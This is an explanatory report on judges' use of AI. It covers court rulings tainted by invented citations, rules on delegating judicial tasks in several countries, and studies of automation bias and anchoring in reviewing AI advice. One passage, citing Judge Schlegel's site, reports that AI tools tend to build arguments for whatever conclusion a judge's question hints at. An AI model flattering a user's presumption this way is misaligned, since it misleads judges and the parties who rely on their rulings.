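| CorMedix, New Jersey | An intern using ChatGPT | An early draft went out without the usual review | The company's lawyers |
| Diversity law, Mississippi | A law clerk using Perplexity | An early draft went out without the usual review | The defendants |
| *Shahid v. Esaam*, Georgia | Probably the husband's lawyer | The judge adopted the lawyer's citations | The wife, on appeal |
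| Protective order, California | The father's lawyer | The judge copied the brief despite a warning | The mother's lawyers, before the ruling |
| Commercial fraud, Quebec | Unknown | Unknown | The defendants allege it on appeal |
| Property dispute, Andhra Pradesh | Apparently the trial judge | Nobody looked up the four judgments before the order | The defendants |

If the two federal judges are right that their drafts skipped review, their cases are weak evidence about how well review works. The Fresno case is more informative because somebody did the checking for the judge and she still signed the error. The text in that case came from a lawyer's brief. Judges were copying from briefs long before chatbots existed, but AI makes the habit riskier because a brief is now more likely to contain invented law.

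In all six cases, the side that lost raised the objection. The winners had no reason to look for errors, and in Georgia and in the domestic partnership case their lawyers added new ones. So courts are relying on losing parties to check their rulings. That works best when the loser has good lawyers, as CorMedix did, but even the faulty opinion in its case stood for more than three weeks. People without lawyers are less able to find the errors. A judgeship reserved for humans would have the same problem if the people it was meant to protect could not check a ruling without help from AI.

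### The errors that never come to light

The largest public collection of these incidents is *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist. It held 1,455 cases in May 2026 and 2,184 by 10 October, but few of them concern judges. It mainly counts decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material. At his discretion, Charlotin makes exceptions for some rulings where people suspect the judge of using AI.

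In October, Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, reviewed the database's 1,492 American entries and counted 885 for people representing themselves and 587 involving lawyers. About 20 named neither, a group that includes judges, prosecutors, expert witnesses and others. This small count doesn't establish that judges have a low error rate. A lawyer's fake citation enters the database when a judge writes about it, but one in a judge's own ruling usually enters only if a higher court writes about it, and most rulings never reach a higher court.

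Judges can also remove evidence of the errors by taking rulings off the public docket, as Neals and Wingate both did. They argued that nobody should mistake the faulty rulings for law. Copies survive in the case files partly because the parties had attached them to their complaints. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations*, the federal courts' administrative office does not count withdrawn opinions. The article advises anyone who loses a case to check the ruling for invented material.

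*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) gives a general formula for the errors an institution catches and misses. If it handles V documents, each with a probability p of containing an error, and reviewers detect a share d of the errors, it catches V × p × d errors and misses V × p × (1 − d). Suppose courts issue 1,000 AI-assisted rulings, 5% contain an error, and reviewers catch 80% of the errors. The courts then catch 40 errors and miss 10. If the number of rulings doubles and the catch rate falls to 40% because everyone is busier, they still catch 40 but miss 60. These numbers are made up, but they show how the count of public scandals could stay steady while more errors go unnoticed.

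Some kinds of error are also easier to catch than others. It is easy to prove that a cited case doesn't exist, and the parties know at once if an order names the wrong people. Omissions are much harder to spot. If an AI draft persuades the judge with real, accurately quoted cases, the losing party can argue on appeal that the result is wrong but can't show that AI suggested it. Lee says the only reliable sign that a judge used AI is a citation that can't be verified.

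The known cases overrepresent carelessness. A judge who looks up every citation will probably never appear in Charlotin's database, but might still adopt the AI clerk's conclusions every day. This doesn't show that such deference is common, or that AI clerks steer judges more than human clerks do, since a human clerk's slanted memo leaves no trace either.

Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge handling disputes in a federal case in California, read a brief containing AI-generated citations and at first believed them. According to Ars Technica's *Judge admits nearly being persuaded by AI hallucinations in court filing* (2025), he "almost" put them into an order before he noticed that he could not verify some of them because they were fake. The law firms had to pay $31,100.

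## What do official rules let judges hand to AI?

Under official rules in many countries, a judge may not let AI decide a case. The rules differ on the work that leads up to the decision, most sharply on drafting the reasons for it. Quebec's courts tell judges never to use generative AI to draft reasons, while Brazil's judicial regulator classes that use as low-risk. Many of the rules are only recommendations, and few would help an outsider discover that a judge had ignored them.

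### Three sets of rules, task by task

England and Wales, Quebec and Brazil are the easiest to compare because their rules name particular tasks. In England and Wales the main text is still the judiciary's guidance of October 2025, which also applies to judges' clerks and assistants. On 9 October 2026 Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI, added a policy for the senior judiciary, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. Quebec's Court of Appeal, Superior Court, Court of Quebec and municipal courts adopted joint guidelines in September 2026. Brazil's rules are in Resolution 615, which the National Council of Justice issued in March 2025. The council supervises every Brazilian court except the Supreme Federal Court, but it does not decide cases.

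| Task | England and Wales | Quebec | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding sources | Not recommended for finding new law, but useful as a reminder | Yes, within a specified set of sources | Low risk |
| Summarising | Yes, with a check for accuracy | Locating information is allowed, analysing facts is not | Low risk |
| Polishing text | Courts have piloted rewriting in accessible language | Yes, if the judge wrote the text | Low risk |
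| Drafting reasons | On neither list in the guidance, but AI must not displace the judge's reasoning | No | Low risk if the judge gives the instructions and settles the final version |
| Assessing evidence | AI must not displace the judge's assessment | No | High risk, with extra safeguards |
| Deciding | No | No | Not without the judge's own review |

One English rule would do a lot to protect a judge's real authority. Under the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary guidance, judges "must always read the underlying documents", so a summary can help them find their way around a file but can't replace it. Reading the documents gives a judge a chance to notice what the summary left out, but it also takes up much of the time that AI could save. According to Rose (2026), *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*, English courts have piloted AI for tasks including summarisation,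 chronology-building and document analysis. Tools for these tasks save the most time when nobody reads the whole file.

The guidance discourages using AI for legal research and analysis, mainly because the tools do them badly. That reason was already weakening when the judiciary last updated the guidance, more than a year ago, and it continues to weaken with each new generation of models. Scottish Legal News reported that the government's planned Crown Court pilot still includes legal research. That may be compatible with the guidance if the pilot uses a tool connected to a proper legal database.

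Birss's position statement relies on a different kind of reason, one that would still apply if the software improved. As Scottish Legal News summarised it, AI may not determine outcomes or displace a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion. But a draft can steer a judge's reasoning without displacing it, so the statement leaves a lot of room for an AI clerk that writes persuasive first drafts.

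Quebec's courts were more specific. According to Lee's summary of their rules, judges may use generative AI to correct, revise, rephrase or translate what they have already written, to do administrative work, and to find information within a specified set of sources. They may not use it for legal reasoning or to analyse facts, and a judge who isn't sure whether a use would amount to deciding something should avoid it. Limiting searches to specified sources should prevent most invented cases, but the searches will still miss any precedent left out of those sources.

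Quebec's framework lists prohibitions without explaining how judges should use AI properly, lawyer Dmitry Shniger complained, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Quebec's judicial AI guidelines tell judges only what not to do* (2026). The Canadian Judicial Council, which oversees federally appointed judges, has also updated its guidelines. They sort uses into permitted, limited and prohibited, Vernier (2026) reported in October in *IA : le Conseil canadien de la magistrature trace la ligne rouge*. The council had already told judges never to delegate their decision-making authority to AI, according to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Appendix C*, an Australian survey of foreign guidelines.

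### American courts write their own lists

American federal judges have no comparable list of tasks, only interim guidance that the judiciary circulated internally on 31 July 2025 and never published. The public knows its contents mainly from a letter that the Administrative Office of the United States Courts (2025) sent to Senator Grassley after the errors in New Jersey and Mississippi. The guidance cautions judges against delegating "core judicial functions", including deciding cases, and recommends extreme caution when they use AI on new legal questions. It also advises users to independently verify everything AI produces, and encourages each court to consider defining which tasks its approved tools may do.

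A permanent replacement is still in preparation. Sidney Thomas, the appeals judge who leads the judiciary's 24-member AI task force, told reporters in September 2026 that it had identified more than 60 issues and made 30 recommendations. Further work may follow over the next year, according to InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. Thomas's examples of useful AI were low-risk. His own court, the Ninth Circuit, uses AI to turn handwritten appeals into readable text, which helps because people without lawyers filed 49% of its appeals last year.

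For now, each of the 94 federal districts is responsible for its own AI policy, Judge Rodriguez of Texas told Law360 (*As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags*, 2026). Individual judges add rules for their own chambers. Judge Neals's written ban on AI drafting applies to his law clerks and interns but not to the judge himself, as the Senate Judiciary Committee describes it in *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*. Grassley asked the judiciary for something "more decisive, meaningful and permanent".

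Local courts in Washington, D.C., adopted a policy in July 2025 that bars anyone from delegating decision-making responsibilities to an AI tool, according to the D.C. Bar's *Guardrails First*. New York's courts followed in October 2025 with a policy that limits judges and staff to approved AI products and requires all of them to take a training course. The policy warns that approval of a product doesn't make it suitable for every task, according to Bloomberg Government's *NY Court System Issues Rules for AI Use by Judges, Staff*. Law360 reported in June 2026 that the National Center for State Courts knew of no state court system that specifically required AI training for judges, but the center may have overlooked New York.

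California has a binding statewide rule on generative AI, but it doesn't cover judges' work on cases. In July 2025 the Judicial Council of California (2025), which makes rules for the state's courts, took up rule 10.430 together with a separate standard for judges. The rule requires any court that allows generative AI to adopt a policy on it, and LAist found that most of the state's trial courts now have one. It covers anything court staff do with AI, but it covers judges only when they do something other than judging, such as running the court. The separate standard covers judges' research, drafts and decisions in cases, and it is advisory.

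### Where assistance turns into decision

Article 15 of Italy's Law 132/2025, in force since October 2025, leaves to the judge every decision about how to interpret and apply the law, how to evaluate facts and evidence, and how to rule. AI may help organise court services and simplify judges' work, and the Ministry of Justice regulates those uses. Article 15 therefore reserves the work of deciding cases rather than the office of judge.

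Article 15 reserves these decisions to the *magistrato*, the holder of the office, without specifying that the holder must be human. If a later law allowed AI systems to become judges, Article 15 would protect their decisions too. Humans who wanted to keep judging would need a separate rule about who may hold the office.

Article 15 also protects formal authority better than real authority. Choosing between two readings of a statute is a decision about interpretation, so the judge has to make it. But the article doesn't stop a judge from asking an AI system which reading is better and adopting its answer, in which case the judge has still legally made the decision.

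The European Union's AI Act regulates the tools rather than the judges. Its list of high-risk systems includes AI intended to help courts research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a set of facts. A research tool can therefore count as high-risk even if it drafts nothing. Companies that make high-risk systems must build them to record their operation and allow human oversight. Under the Act, human overseers should be aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice against better judgment or evidence.

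Recital 61 of the Act, part of its introductory text, states that AI can support judges but that final decision-making must remain a human activity. It is often quoted as a ban on AI judges, but it is weaker than that, because courts use recitals to interpret a law and recitals don't impose duties by themselves. The recital also leaves purely administrative tools, such as software that removes names from judgments, outside the high-risk category.

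Article 6 of the Act exempts some tools on the high-risk list if they don't materially influence the outcome of a decision. The exemption can cover a tool that only improves finished human work or only does a preparatory task. Of all the tests in these rules, material influence comes closest to measuring who has real authority, but it is hard to apply. For example, a bench memo is formally preparatory, but a good one may determine how the judge rules.

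The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the duties on these systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest. The timing matters in Italy because the Ministry of Justice authorises the testing and use of AI in the ordinary courts until the Act fully applies.

Brazil's resolution classifies using AI to help write a ruling as low-risk, provided that the judge gives the instructions, supervises the work and settles the final version. Using AI to weigh evidence or to form conclusions about how the law applies to particular facts is high-risk. Because a full draft of the reasons consists largely of such conclusions, drafting stays low-risk only if the judge supplies the conclusions and the tool supplies the wording. For example, the use is low-risk when a judge has decided a case and asks for a draft that explains the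 decision. If the same judge uploads the file and asks for a ruling, the use is high-risk, although the two drafts may look identical.

Brazil's rules prohibit some uses altogether, such as predicting from people's personality traits whether they will reoffend (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, *JudgeGPT*, 2025).

In China, a 2022 opinion of the Supreme People's Court bars AI from deciding cases in place of judges, however far the technology advances. AI output is for reference only, and judges may stop using a tool at any time. Chinese courts also have software that finds similar cases and drafts judgments, according to Ferrari and colleagues. A country that prohibits AI decisions can therefore still give judges drafts written by AI.

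The international texts are mostly general principles. UNESCO's 2025 guidelines for courts treat AI as a support for human judges. The Council of Europe's guidelines on generative AI in the administration of justice cover transparent reasoning and the state's responsibility for damage the technology causes. National rules on judges' own use of AI mostly do not address that responsibility.

### Should a judge be allowed to start from an AI draft?

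Quebec's ban on AI-drafted reasons follows from the view that judging is a fundamentally human function, which the courts reaffirm in the preamble to the Cour supérieure du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*. Lee quotes their explanation that generative AI "possesses neither judgment nor conscience" and answers to nobody. A more accurate AI clerk would still answer to nobody, so this argument doesn't depend on how many mistakes the tools make.

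Lee adds that a judge's reasons tell the losing side why it lost and let an appeal court check how the judge reached the decision. If an AI system writes the reasons after the judge has chosen a winner, they may justify the decision well but have little to do with why the judge made it. The appeal court would then be reviewing an argument that the judge never made. Lee also thinks it strange to involve a system whose reasoning is opaque even to its designers where an independent court is guaranteed, since independence means deciding free of outside influence.

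The strongest argument against the ban is that courts already tolerate most of this when humans do it. American judges sign reasons their clerks drafted, and those reasons may also have little to do with what persuaded the judge. A defender of the ban could answer that a clerk works for one judge and can explain a draft when asked, while one AI system might write for hundreds of judges and push them all in the same direction. I think that is a better reason to treat the two differently than the point about conscience.

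The limits of the ban are also unclear. Judges may ask AI to rephrase their own text but not to draft their reasons. If a judge asks AI to polish a page of rough notes and gets back six pages with the gaps in the argument filled in, the tool has supplied some of the reasoning, even though the judge wrote the original text.

Brazil's more permissive choice makes sense given its caseload. Ferrari and colleagues report about 83.8 million active cases in 2023, and the average judge closes more than 2,000 a year, or about 8.6 final rulings per working day. An eight-hour day leaves less than an hour for each ruling, even with no time spent on hearings or interim orders. Many of the judgments are nearly identical. Ferrari is a Brazilian federal judge who served on the working group that the council created to regulate generative AI, so she knows the system well but isn't a neutral observer of its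 rules.

Refusing useful help from AI also hurts people waiting for a ruling. The head of civil justice in England and Wales argued this in May 2026, in a speech published by the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary as *Speech by the Master of the Rolls* (2026). He expected AI to enter every aspect of judges' work and to deliver justice faster and at a more proportionate cost. Lee, who supports Quebec's ban, accepts that a tool is tempting when it cuts four hours of drafting to forty minutes, and she blames governments for underfunding the courts.

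But the workload of Brazilian judges also weakens the resolution's safeguard, which relies on the judge to supervise each draft. A judge with less than an hour per ruling has little time to do that. Busier courts have more reason to use AI for drafting, but their judges are less likely to review the drafts carefully. Quebec's rule avoids this problem if judges obey it, though a heavy workload also gives them a reason not to.

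Part of Quebec's caution may be temporary. The courts explain in their announcement, *Utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* (Cour supérieure du Québec, 2026), that the guidelines matter particularly while judges lack a secure, authorised tool. The Superior Court began piloting specialised chatbots for judges in autumn 2025, according to the Comité d'action, a Canadian committee that catalogues AI projects in the courts. A secure tool would remove the worry about confidential files leaking to a commercial company, but it wouldn't answer the objection that judging is a human function.

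### Who would find out?

The disclosure rule in Los Angeles and Riverside covers only documents that AI wrote entirely. The Los Angeles court requires judges to edit AI drafts, so a judge who does so has nothing to disclose. The duty would apply mainly to judges who had broken the editing rule, and they are the least likely to admit it. California's model policy of February 2025 had been stricter, calling for a label on public documents if a "substantial portion" was AI-generated, according to a summary from the Judicial Council of California.

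Judges elsewhere have to disclose even less. The English guidance reminds judges that they generally don't have to describe the research or preparatory work behind a judgment. Lee notes that Quebec's guidelines contain no disclosure duty. American federal judges should consider whether to disclose their use of AI, and to whom.

Judges have respectable reasons not to tell the parties that they used AI. Parties have no general right to see a human clerk's memo, and judges need somewhere private to try out ideas they may later reject. Disclosure might also encourage appeals that challenge the use of AI instead of the ruling's reasoning. But courts can record AI use without disclosing it to the parties. Brazil's resolution lets a judge who drafts with generative AI choose whether to mention it in the ruling, but requires the court's internal system to record it automatically for statistics, monitoring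 and possible audits.

That record makes Brazil's permissive rule easier to check than Quebec's strict one. If the record keeps the judge's instructions, an auditor could see whether the judge had stated a decision before asking for a draft, which a count of AI-assisted rulings couldn't show. But an internal system can't automatically record what a judge does with a private chatbot on a personal phone.

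England's approach could produce similar records. The position statement lets judges use only approved tools, with data stored in the UK and web access disabled, and requires a central steering group to assess each new product or use. The EU's AI Act goes further for high-risk systems by requiring the organisations that use them to keep the automatic logs for at least six months, though an appeal can easily take longer.

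Someone must also be allowed to inspect the records. If a justice ministry could read what judges ask their AI clerks, the government could see into undecided cases, including cases against itself. Oversight by a body within the judiciary, such as Brazil's council, carries less of this risk.

Even a proven breach may have few consequences. Quebec's courts call their guidelines recommendations, and the American letter calls the federal guidance "suggestions". Italy's Article 15 is law, but it sets no penalty and doesn't settle what happens to a ruling if the judge let AI evaluate the evidence. Binding directives didn't settle that question in the Chubut robbery case either.

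Published guidelines can help even if they carry no penalty. Lee wants British Columbia to adopt some so that an accused person can point to the standard a faulty judgment failed to meet. Nobody can do that with the American federal guidance, because the judiciary has not published the text.

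## Do people catch mistakes in AI legal advice?

People catch many of the mistakes in AI legal advice, but wrong advice often shifts their judgment toward it even when they reject it. They seem to do best when a tool shows them exactly where in the file to check its answer. Official rules rely mostly on the judge's own review to stop errors, so their success depends heavily on how well that review works. The evidence is indirect because it comes mainly from law students, members of the public, and judges using simple risk scores.

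### Good and bad reasons to agree with a draft

Suppose an AI clerk reports that a company sued in time over an unpaid debt. The file shows that the last payment came five years before the lawsuit, and the legal limit is four. A judge who would have caught the error by reading the file signs the ruling without checking, because the clerk seems to have dealt with the deadline. This is automation bias, because the recommendation has replaced a check that the judge could have done correctly.

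Anchoring is less obvious. Suppose a judge would award an injured cyclist $40,000 after reading only the evidence. The AI draft proposes $90,000, which the judge considers too high and cuts to $65,000. The judge has overruled the draft and probably thinks of the new figure as their own, yet the draft raised the award by $25,000. Thomson Reuters, which sells legal AI, cites a study of 167 federal magistrate judges in which anchoring and other biases influenced their decisions.

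*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, separates automation bias from anchoring in a way that would also work for courts. It treats automation bias as new errors that appear once people have AI advice, and anchoring as a consistent shift from their unaided estimates toward the AI's. A court that only counted how often its judges reject drafts would miss anchoring like that in the cyclist's case, where the judge rejected the draft.

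Justified deference can look just like automation bias. A judge might check an AI clerk's interest calculations in 300 cases, find one mistake, and then accept the next calculation without redoing it. That calculation may be wrong, but relying on it is sensible because the judge's own arithmetic is probably worse. The same record wouldn't justify trusting the clerk's view of whether a witness lied.

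*From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) argues that trust in legal AI has to be specific to each task, because a tool's success at one task is weak evidence that it will succeed at another. Williams, who works at a New York appeals court, reviewed the state's rules and guidance on AI and found that they repeatedly call for error rates that nobody has measured. There is also no body of evidence on how often reviewers catch the errors.

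A signed draft looks the same whether the judge was careless, anchored on the AI clerk's advice, or right to trust it, and a high rate of adopted drafts doesn't show which of these happened. To find out, researchers need to use cases where they know the right answer and compare people who saw the advice with people who didn't.

### What a careful reader can't see

An error of commission appears in the text, where a reader can find it. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) sorts the false citations in real court filings into five kinds: the case does not exist, the name and reference number belong to different cases, the page number is wrong, the quotation has been altered, or the case is real but does not support the point.

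When an AI tool cites a real case that doesn't support its point, the mistake is easy to miss. A British judge caught one only because they already knew the answer. Commercial research tools make this mistake too. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a study of public defenders, one lawyer said that a tool asked about temporary insanity in Missouri might cite a case that doesn't support its answer.

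Software can do some of this checking. Liu and her co-authors planted errors in excerpts from appeal briefs written before 2022, added some misstatements that AI models had actually made, and asked five models to find the false citations. The best, GPT-5 with search tools, caught 84.4% of them, including 83.2% of misrepresented cases but only 52.8% of wrong page numbers. Judging by its published scores, about six in ten of the citations it flagged were fine, so a person would still have to check them. Newer models probably do better, although some of the failures came from missing access to legal databases, which a better model wouldn't fix.

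Errors of omission, as Williams also stresses, come to light only when somebody redoes the tool's work.

An AI clerk might draft a ruling that lets a landlord evict a tenant, citing four real cases accurately but omitting a fifth that goes the other way, decided last year by a court whose rulings bind the judge. The judge looks up and reads all four cases and finds nothing wrong. To discover the fifth, the judge would have to frame the legal question independently, search for cases, read the results and check whether later decisions changed the law. Doing this for every draft would remove most of the benefit of having the clerk, but without it the judge is trusting the clerk to have found everything that matters. A New York judge whom Williams cites identified this kind of omission, the neglect of controlling appeal decisions, as a major problem in AI-generated filings.

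Omissions are easier to find when the source is a single document. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) describes a tool that flags omissions and unsupported claims in summaries of depositions, which are records of sworn testimony taken before trial. A person or a program can compare a whole deposition with its summary. Omitted cases are harder to find because case law is far larger, and deciding whether an old case is relevant often takes legal judgment.

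The experiments that follow mostly test errors of commission. In nearly all of them, participants had the evidence they needed in front of them, so the results probably overstate how well people would notice when a draft left something out.

### Wrong advice about guilt

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested whether the timing of wrong advice matters. They recruited 150 members of the public in Spain to judge three defendants, one accused of homicide, one of making threats and one of trespassing. For each case, participants read seven witness statements that all pointed toward guilt or all toward innocence, though two were somewhat ambiguous. They also saw whether a supposed AI system rated the probability of guilt as high or low. The system was right about the first two defendants and wrong about the third.

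Half of the participants saw the AI's assessment first, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgment. The others gave their own judgment first and then confirmed or changed the AI's assessment. For their own judgment, participants chose between a high, medium and low probability of guilt.

| Share of participants who were accurate | Saw the AI first | Judged first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgment, when the AI was wrong | 36.8% | 66.2% |
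| Decision with the wrong advice on screen | 34.2% | 43.2% |
| Own judgment in both cases where the AI was right | 63.2% | 35.1% |

Participants who judged the third defendant before seeing the wrong advice were more likely to judge accurately than those who had already seen it. The effect was moderate, with a Cramér's V of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. Once they saw the advice, their accuracy fell from 66.2% to 43.2%, which was no longer significantly different from the other group's.

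Only 25 of the 150 people endorsed the AI's wrong assessment, while 58 stuck to the accurate answer. The other 67 settled on "medium", a compromise between the witnesses and the AI. They had noticed that something was wrong but weren't confident enough to overrule the AI.

Agudo and colleagues then ran a larger version with 260 Spanish speakers from several countries. Participants rated the probability of guilt from 0 to 100 in nine cases, three of which came with wrong advice. The researchers also removed the ambiguous statements so that the right answer would be obvious. When the witnesses pointed to innocence, participants who judged first gave an average rating of 18.1, compared with 28.2 for those who had already seen the wrong advice. When the witnesses pointed to guilt, the averages were 79.8 and 70.8. The wrong advice therefore moved people by nine or ten points, about half a standard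 deviation in each direction (Cohen's d of 0.53 and 0.48). Correct advice made no significant difference, although it had seemed to help in the smaller experiment.

As before, few people adopted the errors outright, with between 21% and 24% of each group accepting the wrong advice at least once in three chances. But only about 30% of each group got all three cases right with the advice on screen, again with no significant difference between the groups. Agudo and colleagues interpret this pattern as anchoring, which fits it better than automation bias does.

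This is limited evidence about judges, because the participants were not lawyers and their mistakes could not send anyone to prison. They also didn't know how accurate the system was, so those who moved toward its answer may have assumed it had information the witnesses lacked. That would be a poor guess here, but it isn't an absurd way to treat a second opinion. A draft ruling also gives reasons, unlike a bare "high" or "low". The judge can check those reasons, but they can also make a wrong answer more convincing.

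Disagreeing with the AI was probably easier in the experiment than it would be in court. It took an extra click and a choice from a menu, whereas a judge who rejects a draft may have to write another one. The International AI Safety Report by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people corrected an AI's mistakes less often when doing so took more effort.

### Debt cases in Los Angeles

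The best evidence in favour of AI clerks comes from the Los Angeles court, but from a different tool than the one it is piloting for rulings. When someone sued over a debt doesn't respond, the company suing can ask for a default judgment, a ruling in its favour without a trial. Defendants in Los Angeles respond in only 6% of debt collection cases. This means the losing side, which usually found the errors in the scandals over invented citations, is almost never present.

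Court staff therefore have to check the company's papers themselves. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports that as many as 30,000 such requests a year go to staff for review. The researchers estimate that the court's research attorneys spend an average of four minutes on each, verifying more than a dozen legal requirements. The files in the study averaged about 55 pages, so four minutes allows less than five seconds a page.

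The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment to a debt buyer, a company that buys unpaid debts. At least three trained law students reviewed each case, and the majority view counted as the right answer. By that standard, 4% of the cases had defects that should have prevented any judgment, such as a lawsuit filed too late. Another 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount, and 32% had errors that the company should have corrected before any judgment. The researchers had picked more than 90 cases at the request stage. The court rejected none of these, although six had defects serious enough to rule out a judgment. If 4% holds for all 30,000 requests, about 1,200 people a year lose cases that the court should have thrown out.

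Unaided human review can be very weak, so a fair test of an AI clerk has to compare it with four-minute review by tired staff rather than with an ideal judge. The researchers worked with the court's judges and attorneys to build the Default Assistant, a tool that runs on GPT-4.1, a model from early 2025. For each legal requirement, the tool pulls relevant quotations and tables from the company's papers, confirms that they appear there, and only then recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied". The reviewer can click on a citation to see the passage highlighted on the original page.

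The researchers recruited 66 law students and trained them for 80 minutes in a session they had designed with one of the court's attorneys. The students then went to separate rooms, where one group worked with the tool and the other without it. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each, and judged seven requirements per case. Each group completed 204 case reviews.

Students with the tool were more accurate by 5.3 percentage points and took 25.9% less time per requirement. Their confidence rose only slightly, and the rise was not statistically significant. The gains varied a lot between requirements:

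| Requirement | Students alone | Students with the tool | Tool alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and time limit | 78% | 88% | 87% |
| Amount owed when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 95% | 94% |
| Debtor's last known address | 85% | 92% | 89% |
| Chain of owners of the debt | 88% | 93% | 92% |
| Evidence that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 98% | 96% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 99% | 98% |
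| Request matches the original complaint | 90% | 91% | 93% |

The first three gains are statistically significant. Those requirements involve searching pages of evidence for one fact, and a person can check a highlighted date much faster than they can find it. Worledge and colleagues suggest looking for other court tasks where checking an answer is much faster than finding it, but finding an omitted precedent isn't one of them.

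The students caught most of the tool's mistakes. But for several requirements, some accepted a wrong recommendation in cases that unaided students had judged correctly, which is automation bias in the strict sense. The numbers were small, and the gains from following good advice outweighed the losses.

In the table, the tool alone was right about 93% of the time, averaged over the seven requirements, and the students using it were right about 94% of the time. If they had caught more than half of its mistakes and changed nothing else, they would have been right more than 96% of the time. They must therefore have also rejected a fair number of correct recommendations, which offset most of the benefit of catching mistakes.

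Serious defects were rare, so the study provides less evidence about them. Of 11 case reviews with a defect that should have blocked judgment, students working alone spotted eight and students with the tool spotted nine. When the chain of owners was defective, both groups missed three of six. The clearest improvement was in spotting requests that didn't match the complaint. Students with the tool caught 17 of 18, and those without it caught 11.

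The students were newer to the work than court staff, but they had a checklist and more than twice the time, and even without the tool they rejected more bad claims than the court had. With only four minutes per case, court staff might benefit more from the tool, because they can't read the file at all without it. Or they might just click through its recommendations. The experiment lasted one evening, so it can't show how reviewers behave after months of mostly good advice. The researchers are planning a year-long study inside the court, which should give better evidence on this.

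How a tool presents its help may matter as much as its accuracy. Worledge and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Nielsen and others with 206 law students, in which highlighting the important parts of a legal complaint cut the time needed by 30% without a measurable loss of quality. AI summaries alone saved no time and didn't improve the work. Highlighting keeps readers in the original document, which a summary lets them skip.

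### Does it matter that the adviser is a machine?

People's behaviour doesn't clearly show that they are more careful with a machine's advice than with a colleague's, although some surveys suggest that they distrust AI in court. In *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials*, Watamura, Liu and Ioku (2025) asked Japanese adults to imagine being jurors in a murder trial where a veteran judge and an AI system disagreed about whether the defendant should go to prison or receive a suspended sentence. The participants then gave their own view on a scale from 1 (suspended sentence) to 8 (prison).

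The researchers expected people to side with the human judge in cases that call for compassion, such as a woman who killed her violent husband, but found no sign of this. Sentences depended strongly on mitigating circumstances (an average of 3.43 with them and 5.20 without), but whether the judge or the AI had recommended prison made no significant difference. A second experiment, about a man who killed his mother, had the same result.

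This is weaker evidence of equal trust than it sounds. The two recommendations always conflicted, and no group decided without recommendations, so the participants may have ignored both. Many were also not reading closely. Only 787 of the 1,735 people who began the first experiment passed the attention checks, as did 860 of the 1,731 who began the second.

Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues (2025), in *Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals' Trust in Algorithms*, surveyed 1,019 people, including police officers, paralegals, lawyers and some judges, in October and November 2022. The respondents expressed doubts about algorithms, but when predicting whether an offender would commit another crime, they gave more weight to an algorithm's advice than to advice from their peers or an experienced judge. In decisions about warrants based on facial recognition, they relied on an algorithm more than on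 eyewitnesses or anonymous informants. Sentencing was the only decision in which they gave some human advisers, namely prosecutors and an experienced probation officer, more weight than the algorithm. A judge's public scepticism about AI therefore does not reliably predict how that judge will treat its advice.

In *Decision-makers' Processing of AI Algorithmic Advice*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021) found no automation bias in three experiments on public-sector decisions, one of them with 1,345 civil servants. But some participants followed advice more readily when it fitted a stereotype. This suggests that review can also fail because readers are least likely to recheck errors that match what they already believe.

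AI clerks that adapt to their users could make this worse. *When the Tool Shapes the Thinking*, an article on the website of the Louisiana appeals judge Scott Schlegel, warns that if a judge's question hints at a conclusion, the tool tends to build an argument for it. The judge's own first impression then comes back looking like independent research. The article advises judges to read the record and hear the arguments before turning to AI.

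### Judges who overrule risk scores

Judges have for years used algorithmic risk scores, which estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit another crime. Most come from fairly simple statistical formulas. The Public Safety Assessment, a common American tool for pretrial release decisions, uses nine factors. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review how judges use such scores and mainly find that they have changed decisions only modestly.

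The strongest study discussed is a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment with a sample of 1,891. Judges who received its recommendations followed them 70% of the time, but their error rates in predicting who would reoffend did not differ significantly from those of judges who decided without it. Many of the judges who followed a recommendation would presumably have made the same decision anyway, so the 70% figure doesn't measure how often the recommendations swayed them.

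Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that judges show no sign of relying too much on risk scores. In Virginia, the scores' influence on sentencing even declined over time. This evidence challenges the fear that judges will inevitably rubber-stamp the advice they get.

But judges who overrule an algorithm don't always catch its mistakes. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022) studied bail judges who could depart from an algorithm's recommendation. When they did, 90% of them performed worse than the algorithm, and most chose no better than at random. A later version of the study, summarised by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, found that the better judges were more likely to detain people facing violent charges or whose cases had aggravating features. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which does little to predict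 misconduct. There were only 62 judges, but the result makes sense, because overruling helps when a judge has relevant information that the algorithm lacks.

Whether deferring to an algorithm helps judges also depends on the algorithm. In the Public Safety Assessment trial, the tool's recommendations were harsher than necessary and less accurate than the decisions judges made alone, so following them more often would not have helped.

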